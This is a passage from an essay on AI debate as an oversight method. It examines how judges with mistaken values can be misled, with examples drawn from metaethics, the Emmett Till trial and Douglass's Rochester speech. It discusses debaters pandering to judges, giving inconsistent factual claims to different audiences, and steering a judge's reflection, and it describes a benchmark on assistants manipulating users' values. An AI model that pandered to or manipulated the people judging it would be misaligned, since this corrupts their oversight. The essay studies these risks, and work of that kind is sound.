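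Two of the arguments that Jansson and Strimling used show the difference. One supports same-sex marriage on the grounds that stable relationships make for a stable society and that marriage gives children stability. This is a real reason to support it, and someone who cares about social order can check whether it is true. The other supports universal healthcare as a way of "purifying America" of infectious diseases spread by people without insurance. It is reasonable to argue that people who can't afford a doctor may stay infectious longer and pass the disease on, but this argument also encourages readers to think of uninsured people as dirty.

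The Supreme Court's test in *Old Chief* helps here. If the debater can make the point about infection in plain words, the talk of purification adds only disgust. The plain version is still reframed, because it appeals to a concern for protecting the community, and it gives a judge with that concern a good reason. The same sentence can therefore contain both translation and pandering, and an opponent should object to the wording without dismissing the reason.

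Comparing what the debater tells different judges would also help. A debater might tell a traditional judge that same-sex marriage will leave family life much as it was, and tell a reforming judge that it will transform family life. Each speech may sound like a fair translation of the case into that judge's values, but the two predictions are incompatible. An honest debater can vary its reasons and emphasis from judge to judge, but its account of the facts should stay the same. Organisers could check this by having the debater argue before two imaginary judges with opposite values and giving both speeches to the opponent.

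Reframing should generally count as translation when it passes these checks, because otherwise debaters would have to give judges reasons that mean nothing to them. But the debate can still be incomplete. Suppose the judge deciding about same-sex marriage cares a great deal about social stability and hardly at all about equal treatment. One debater argues that marriage makes couples more stable, and the other that sudden changes to an old institution are unsettling. Both are arguing fairly from the judge's values. Neither mentions that the present law is unfair to the couples, because this judge would give them no credit for it. The opponent of policy A, by contrast, had something to gain by telling the judge about B.

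## What a verdict is worth when the judge's values are mistaken

A judge who gives equal treatment too little weight can hear two fair debaters, consider everything they say and still reach a bad verdict. Further debate may make the verdict worse, because a good debate helps judges apply the values they already have.

An invented example shows how large the damage can be. A care home has to decide whether residents with mild dementia may go out alone. Option X lets them come and go freely. It scores 8 out of 10 for liberty but 3 for welfare, because some residents will get lost in winter. Option Y requires a companion, and scores 4 for liberty and 9 for welfare. Both debaters accept these scores, so the judge only has to decide how much weight to give liberty and welfare.

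| Weight on liberty | Weight on welfare | X | Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 5.5 | X |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.0 | Y |

If *w* is the weight on liberty, the two options tie when

8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*),

which gives *w* = 0.6. A judge can therefore choose correctly without having exactly the right weights, as long as they are on the right side of 0.6.

Suppose that 0.4 and 0.6 are right, but the home's judges use 0.7 and 0.3. Without debate, they choose X 70% of the time and Y the other 30%, when they misread a figure or forget a consideration. Debate corrects most of these mistakes, so they now choose X 95% of the time. This amplifies the effect of their mistaken values. Judged by their own values, their accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, but judged by the right values, it falls from 30% to 5%, because they chose Y only by mistake.

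It would look like success to an observer, because the verdicts would be more consistent and the judges would probably say, sincerely, that the debate had helped them.

### What would make a value wrong

The example assumes that one pair of weights is right. What "right" means here depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true.

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes. On this view, a judge who overestimates how much liberty matters is mistaken, even if the judge is calm, informed and consistent, and everyone else could make the same mistake.

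Constructivists think moral truth depends more on us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that normative truths, if there are any, are not fixed by facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. On one version, the right rule for the care home might be the one people would accept if they didn't know whether they would be a resident, a nurse or an anxious daughter. The judge's weights would be mistaken if people in that position would reject them.

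The philosopher Sharon Street starts from the individual instead. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains her view that a person's reasons are whatever follows from their own practical point of view. People can still be wrong about their reasons. A woman who judges that she must get to Rome immediately has a reason to take a plane, even if she hasn't realised that nothing else would get her there in time. Another woman thinks she should live a long and healthy life, but also that she should eat a bowl of chili, which contains nuts she is allergic to. Street says the judgment about a long life overrides the one about the chili because it is more deeply hers, meaning that it supports, and is supported by, many other things she thinks she has reason to do. The care home's judge would be mistaken in this sense if a weight of 0.7 on liberty conflicted with something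 the judge cared about more deeply, such as never leaving a confused person in danger.

Subjectivists hold that what is valuable for a person depends on what that person cares about. In the simplest version, the judge can be wrong only about the facts or about what they themselves care about. More careful versions refer to what the judge would care about after full reflection, and are then hard to tell apart from Street's view. *Subjectivism and moral authority* imagines a system called Clippy that wants to make paperclips and would still want to after reflecting exhaustively and knowing every non-normative fact. A subjectivist can oppose Clippy but can't say that it has made a mistake.

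Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, worries about the idea that the endpoint of reflection constitutes the truth. Nothing seems to constrain such an inquiry. It could veer towards maximising bricks and, by staying on that course, make bricks the right thing to maximise. I think this worry is more serious in a debate than in solitary philosophical reflection, because a debater is in effect rewarded for steering the inquiry. If the judge's reflection could reach several conclusions, and whichever it reaches is correct, then a debater who steers the judge to its own answer also makes that answer true. A constructivist or subjectivist who wants to use debate therefore needs to explain which kinds of steering don't make an answer true.

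A judge's values can also fail to settle the question. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* imagines someone at a café who judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also judges the reverse, with neither judgment deeper than the other. Street holds that judgments that conflict this directly aren't genuine judgments, so they create no reasons. It seems to follow that this person has no reason to eat either dish, although both are nice and she is hungry. The article treats this as an objection to constructivism, and it is a good one. Anyone who accepts constructivism anyway has to accept that some judges have no correct verdict to reach, even though a debater could still win in front of such a judge by mentioning only the soup.

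### Reflection from a bad start

On all these views except the simplest subjectivism, reflection should improve a judge's values. The standard objection is that reflective equilibrium, which adjusts principles and judgments until they fit, may only make the judge's initial views more consistent. Richard Brandt pointed out that nobody had given a reason to think the beliefs a person is surest of at the start are more credible than the rest. If they aren't, making them fit together produces beliefs that are coherent but unfounded.

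In 1974, Peter Singer asked why we shouldn't assume that our moral judgments come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped a group survive. He later made the point with two cases. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but they would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Singer argues that our ancestors evolved a strong emotional response to hands-on violence because they faced it for so long, while diverting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. He sees no moral importance in how long a method of killing has existed.

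Defenders reply that a person can consider Singer's theory during reflection and revise the judgments it discredits. Singer thinks a method that can accommodate every criticism in this way is close to vacuous. T. M. Scanlon answers that the method still rules out declaring any class of judgments justified or worthless before reflection begins. But the defenders' reply also works only if people can correct for a bias once they know about it. In a study cited in the same encyclopedia entry, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers' judgments changed with the order and wording of the cases. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

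Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave a stark version of the objection in 2010. Suppose someone believes that killing people at random is morally required. The person is well informed, calm and confident, and stands to gain nothing. The belief then qualifies as a considered judgment, and reflection has to start from it. Excluding unjustified beliefs at the outset would avoid this, but most supporters of reflective equilibrium refuse to do so because they think reflection is how we find out which beliefs are justified. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also opposes any preselection of judgments. It compares the person in the example with a scientist unshakeably committed to creationism, who may follow every procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions without discrediting science.

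The comparison with science is a fair defence of the method, but it is less reassuring to someone affected by a particular verdict, because thousands of other scientists can correct a creationist colleague, while a debate may have only one judge.

Brandt wanted to replace moral judgments with desires that persist after being thoroughly tested against facts and logic. Norman Daniels argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the society that biased people's moral judgments also shaped their desires, and that Brandt's procedure would not remove that influence. A method that exposes the sources of bias to criticism may work better than one that treats desires as morally neutral facts.

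This is an argument *ad hominem* in the old sense. It shows that Brandt can't use the complaint about bias against Rawls and keep his own theory, but it doesn't show that considered judgments are reliable. Daniels grants that the objection has some force. We trust scientific observation partly because we can explain how eyes and instruments detect what is there, and nobody has a similar explanation for moral judgment. He suggests that it may be too early to demand one, and that we can't give one for mathematics or logic either.

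He also thinks the objection misdescribes what gets tested. Daniels (2010), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, first published in 1979, blames the problem on the common view that a moral theory consists only of judgments and the principles that account for them. With only those two layers, there is nothing to check the judgments against. Wide reflection adds background theories, which can count against both the judgments and the principles.

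In one of his examples, many people start out thinking that rationing medical treatment by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everybody ages but people don't change race, so a policy that treats the old and the young differently doesn't have to treat any person worse than another if it applies over whole lives. Some people who notice this come to accept rationing by age in certain conditions, which they didn't expect to do at the start. A plain fact about ageing changed their minds, and an opponent in a debate could have supplied it in one sentence.

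### The coherent Caligula

In 1999 Allan Gibbard described an imagined Caligula whom this process would never correct. He wants other people to suffer as much as possible, knows all the relevant facts, and has no commitment that conflicts with this aim. Gibbard was reviewing the work of Christine Korsgaard, who argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. Her argument implies that Caligula has made a mistake in reasoning that someone could in principle show him. If Gibbard is right, coherence has no moral content of its own, and a monstrous person can be perfectly coherent.

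Street accepts the unwelcome conclusion that her Caligula has reason to torture people. She argues that this seems absurd mainly because we picture a human being with a nasty streak, whereas a creature with no fellow feeling at all would be more like an alien. The rest of us would also have excellent reasons to lock him up. A subjectivist might call him dreadful without also calling him mistaken, as a realist would.

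If Caligula were the judge in a debate, the differences between realists and constructivists would hardly matter. No honest debater could win against an opponent who promised more suffering, because Caligula would have no values that an honest debater could appeal to. Realists and constructivists would both advise the organisers to find another judge, and the organisers would have to rely on their own values to choose one. Every debate system depends on its organisers' values in this way, although this is easier to overlook when the judge is an ordinary person.

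Ordinary judges are much less coherent, which gives an opponent something to argue from. Even the historical Caligula was supposedly devoted to his horse. Someone with a bad value usually also has an attachment to a friend, a principle or a memory that conflicts with it, and an opponent can begin the argument there.

The theories differ on how far debate can correct a judge's mistaken values. If Street's constructivism is right, the judge's own point of view determines what counts as a mistake about values, so a perfect opponent could in principle always find an argument that corrects the mistake from that point of view. If realism is right, some judges start too far from the truth for any argument to correct them, and even a perfectly run debate may end in a stable error. People who are optimistic about debate on moral questions are therefore assuming either something like constructivism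 or that most judges already have roughly the right values.

### Sumner, Mississippi, and Rochester, New York

In August 1955 two white men, Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam, took a fourteen-year-old Black boy, Emmett Till, from his great-uncle's house in Mississippi and murdered him. At their trial in the town of Sumner, the great-uncle, Moses Wright, identified Milam as one of the men who had come to the house. The defence argued that the body found in the river might not be Till's. In closing, defence lawyer John Whitten told the jurors, all white men, that he was sure "every last Anglo-Saxon one of you has the courage to free these men". They acquitted both defendants in a little over an hour. A few months later, safe from a second trial, the two men sold a magazine their account of the killing.

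Whitten appealed to a value the jurors already held, loyalty to other white people. Many of them had held it all their lives and would still have defended it the next morning. The appeal was improper because that loyalty had no bearing on whether the defendants had killed the boy, but a juror who put race above the law would not have seen that as an objection.

The prosecutor, Gerald Chatham, also appealed to what he thought were the jurors' values. He told them that the worst Till could have deserved was a beating, but he still lost the case. We can't know how many votes Whitten's remark changed, since some of the jurors had probably made up their minds before the trial began.

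Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, faced a different audience on 5 July 1852, when he spoke about Independence Day at the invitation of an anti-slavery society in Rochester. He began by praising the men who signed the Declaration of Independence. Then he asked what the holiday could mean to a slave, and whether his listeners needed him to prove that slavery was wrong. He argued that slaveholders had already conceded that a slave is a man, because they had passed laws about slaves that nobody would pass about cattle. Virginia, he said, had seventy-two crimes for which a Black man could be put to death and only two for which a white man could, and Southern states punished people for teaching slaves to read. He also saw no need to argue that a man is entitled to liberty, telling his listeners, "You have already declared it."

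This argument rests almost entirely on the audience's own premises. The value premise is that all men have a right to liberty, and the factual premise is that slaves are men. Douglass used the slaveholders' own laws to stop anyone from denying the factual premise. Anyone who still rejected the conclusion had to reject the value premise, and some politicians did. John C. Calhoun told the Senate in 1848 that there was not a word of truth in the claim that all men are born free and equal. In 1854 Senator John Pettit called the Declaration's self-evident truth a self-evident lie. Most of Douglass's Rochester audience already opposed slavery, so we can learn little from the speech about how often such an argument converts people who don't.

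An argument isn't honest just because it extends a principle rather than asking for an exception to one. Douglass extended a principle to people his audience had left out, while Whitten asked jurors to make an exception, but defenders of slavery extended principles too. In the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, Chief Justice Taney applied the constitutional rule that government may not deprive people of property without due process to slaveholders who brought slaves into the western territories. His inference was no worse than Douglass's. The difference is in which principle deserved extending, and we can't judge that from the form of the argument.

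### When a judge can be corrected from within

Douglass's listeners could correct their country's practice because they professed a principle that condemned it. A judge can likewise correct a mistaken value if they hold another value or belief that conflicts with it and that they would keep if forced to choose. The conflict alone isn't enough, since Calhoun saw the same one Douglass did and resolved it by rejecting the principle.

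An opponent can sometimes test how a judge would respond before relying on that response. In the care home, moving from Y to X gains four points of liberty and loses six of welfare, or three points of welfare for every two of liberty. The opponent can look for a trade-off in the same ratio where the judge has no settled habit of favouring liberty. For example, leaving the medicine cupboard unlocked might gain the residents two points of liberty and lose them three of welfare. A judge who puts a weight of 0.7 on liberty should agree to unlock it, since 0.7 × 2 is more than 0.3 × 3. A judge who refuses is behaving as if the weight were below 0.6, and at any such weight Y is the better option. The judge may still find a relevant difference between cupboards and front doors, but will have to think about why liberty should count for more in one case than in the other.

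A mistaken value is also fairly easy to correct when it depends on a false belief. If the judge puts so much weight on liberty only because they believe that people with dementia soon become miserable indoors, evidence about how residents feel may lower that weight without any moral argument.

A mistaken value is much harder to correct when the judge's other values have already adapted to it. A man brought up to believe in racial loyalty may have learned a history, a theology and a set of manners that all support it. Each makes the others more convincing, so when an opponent attacks one, he can defend it with the rest. Huckleberry Finn's respect for slaveholders' property had this kind of support. In Daniels's terms, the man has the background theories that wide reflective equilibrium calls for, but they are wrong.

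A judge may also have the means to correct a mistaken value and not use them. The jurors in Sumner had sworn to decide on the evidence, and most of them would presumably have said that murder is wrong and that an oath before God is binding. These were better premises than Chatham's remark about a beating. But a guilty verdict would have badly hurt a juror's standing among his neighbours, and nobody made him explain his vote. What correction there was came from other people. Till's mother had insisted on an open coffin, and photographs of her son's body had appeared in the Black press, whose readers drew their own conclusions.

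### Letting the opponent attack the value

The simplest safeguard is to let the opponent argue that the value premise is wrong. The rules of debate allow this, but training rewards debaters for winning. If nine judges in ten are firmly attached to liberty, a debater for Y who says that the home overrates liberty will usually lose, so training will teach it to dispute the number of people who get lost instead. Debaters will therefore challenge a mistaken value less often the more judges share it.

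Organisers could avoid this problem by holding a separate debate about the value first, before the judge knows which option it supports. Someone who would refuse to give ground on liberty in an argument about front doors may be more open-minded about how much it matters in general. Or they could reward a third debater for any change in the judge's weights that lasts until the following week. Both ideas need testing, and both give AI systems a reason to change what people value, which many developers would rather avoid.

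Some researchers treat that as a fault in an assistant. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how far 25 AI models support their users' agency, meaning people's capacity to shape their own future by acting on purpose. One of the six behaviours it tests is avoiding value manipulation. A simulated user states a very unusual value, such as one involving palindromes, and asks about a decision in which acting on it would mean giving up something conventional, such as money. The benchmark checks whether the model accepts the value and follows it through or steers the user back towards the money. An unrequested argument that palindromes don't matter would presumably count as steering. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation.

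Sturgeon and colleagues want an assistant to volunteer corrections to a user's factual beliefs but not to a user's values. In another test, the simulated user pastes in a paragraph containing one false statement and makes no request, and the assistant should correct the statement anyway.

That seems a reasonable default for somebody choosing a house with a palindromic number, because the choice harms nobody else and the user asked for help with the house. The researchers avoided values that might conflict with laws or company policies because they didn't want to measure how models respond to harmful requests. We therefore can't draw conclusions from their test about a juror who believes in racial loyalty.

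A debate should usually differ from this. The judge has agreed to hear both sides, so an attack on the value isn't unsolicited, and the judge knows that the opponent is trying to win. Most important, the verdict often affects other people. A resident with dementia has an interest in whether the judge's view of liberty is right, and can't protect that interest if the opponent is too polite to question the view. But where the judge is choosing only for themselves, as with the holiday in Bali, the assistant's rule looks right for a debate too. An opponent could fairly say that Bali will be too hot, or that the judge enjoyed a cold holiday last year, but shouldn't lecture the judge on why people ought not to care about warmth.

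### Panels of judges

Another option is to use more judges. The Marquis de Condorcet published the relevant theorem in 1785. Suppose that each member of a group chooses between two answers, is right with probability *p*, and votes independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right, and its chance approaches zero. For eleven judges, the probability of a correct majority is

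Σ C(11, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 6 to *k* = 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from eleven. Judges who are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority about 75% of the time. Judges who are each right 40% of the time manage it about 25% of the time, so the organisers would have done better with one of them.

At the care home, a panel of eleven judges with the original accuracy of 30% each would be right about 8% of the time. After debate has reduced each judge's accuracy to 5%, the panel would be right roughly once in 170,000 debates.

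Real judges don't vote independently, particularly if they share a culture. If all eleven always voted alike, the panel would be exactly as accurate as one judge, no better if the judges are usually right and no worse if they are usually wrong. A more basic difficulty with questions of value is that the theorem is useful only to someone who knows whether the judges are right more or less than half the time, and nobody can measure that without an answer key.

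Who is on the panel therefore matters more than how many people are on it. The twelve jurors in Sumner included no women, because Mississippi didn't allow them to serve, and no Black people, because the county chose jurors from a list of registered voters that had none. Adding more jurors from that list would not have changed the verdict. One Black juror could not have convicted the two men alone but might have prevented their acquittal, because the verdict had to be unanimous.

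Requiring more than a simple majority has the same effect in general. If each of the eleven judges is right 40% of the time and a verdict needs nine votes, the chance of a wrong verdict drops from 75% to about 12%. But the panel then reaches no verdict in seven debates out of eight, so the organisers need a plan for those debates.

A varied panel should include people the decision affects. The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and their service providers for a study of disadvantage, and revised their theory in response, according to the encyclopedia's current entry on reflective equilibrium. The care home could do the same with residents, families and night staff. People who have got lost may know something about both liberty and welfare that the scores leave out.

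A varied panel can split without anyone being biased. Rawls came to think that free people who reason carefully will go on disagreeing about fundamental values, because the questions are complex and people's experiences differ. Scanlon suggests tracing two people's reflections back to the point where they diverged and asking which of them made the better decision there. Unlike a vote count alone, this might show that seven judges on a panel never considered the residents' views, which is worth correcting, or that they considered everything and simply care more about liberty.

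Agreement is better evidence that a verdict is right when the people who agree start from different values. If a libertarian, a nurse and a devout Catholic all reach the same verdict for their own reasons, their agreement probably isn't due to a mistake in any one outlook. They could still share a mistake, as people of very different outlooks once did about slavery.

### Conditional verdicts

A judge can give a conditional verdict, which states what the winner depends on instead of declaring one. For the care home, the verdict would be that X is better if liberty deserves more than 60% of the weight, and Y is better if it deserves less. The judge then asserts only what the debate has established, and the verdict would be equally correct from a judge with the wrong weights, as long as that judge understood the scores.

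A conditional verdict also stays useful when people change their minds. If the home later decides that it has been overrating liberty, it can look up which of its past decisions would change without holding the debates again. In training, developers could reward debaters for getting the condition right. The debaters would then be arguing about something closer to a factual question, and debate has already done well on factual questions in experiments. The model would also not learn that X is the answer unconditionally.

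Making jurors write down the condition their verdict depends on can be revealing. A juror in Sumner would have had to sign a statement that the defendants should go free if loyalty to white neighbours outranks the evidence. Some jurors might have signed it, while others would have written something about the identity of the body, which a later reader could at least have checked.

The drawback of conditional verdicts is that somebody still has to choose. The night nurse has to lock the front door or leave it unlocked, and can't decide which from "it depends how much you value liberty". Conditional verdicts leave the decision about values to whoever acts on them, which is an improvement only if that person has better values than the judge, or more right to decide. They also get harder to use as values are added, from a single threshold for two values to a rule that few people could read for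 ten. And values can affect the scores themselves, since someone had to decide that letting confused people go out in January rates 8 for liberty rather than 5.

### Waiting, or choosing something tolerable

When people disagree, Irving and Askell recommend options that are reasonable whoever turns out to be right, and the care home may have one. Suppose option Z lets residents go out alone within the village, wearing a tag so that staff can find them, and scores 6 for liberty and 7 for welfare. The table shows how far each option falls short of the best one under each pair of weights.

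| Option | Shortfall if liberty deserves 0.7 | Shortfall if liberty deserves 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2.0 |
| Y | 1.0 | 0 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Z is not the best option under either pair of weights, so a debater who knew that the judge used one of them would have no reason to propose it. It would be the best of the three if the right weight for liberty were between 0.5 and about 0.67. But somebody who doubted the judge's weights would probably choose Z, because it is not much worse than the best option under either pair. Organisers could ask debaters for such an option, and reward the one whose proposal does least badly across several sets of values. They would still have to decide which sets to include, because adding Caligula's would count against every option that kept the residents safe.

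If no such option exists, delay is still possible. Irving and Askell argue for delay on the grounds that doing nothing, even if it is not the best choice, leaves the world as it would have been without a powerful AI system.

A judge with mistaken values often feels no doubt, so organisers shouldn't rely on the judge to ask for more time. The jury in Sumner was out for little more than an hour. A split in a varied panel, or a verdict that changes with small changes in the weights, would be a better signal that a delay is needed. Organisers should also use the delay to bring in different people or new evidence, because a judge who spends another month thinking about the same transcript, with the same background beliefs, will probably become more confident.

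Delaying a decision isn't always safe, either. Irving and Askell's advice is sound for the risk they have in mind, which is that a powerful system might cause a catastrophe. But if the existing arrangement is the mistake, waiting prolongs it, and usually harms people who had no part in judging. When Douglass spoke in Rochester, American slaveholders held more than three million people in slavery, and many respectable politicians thought the question of slavery needed more time. A debate system that falls back on delay should set a date for deciding, and ask the people who will be harmed by waiting whether they can bear it.
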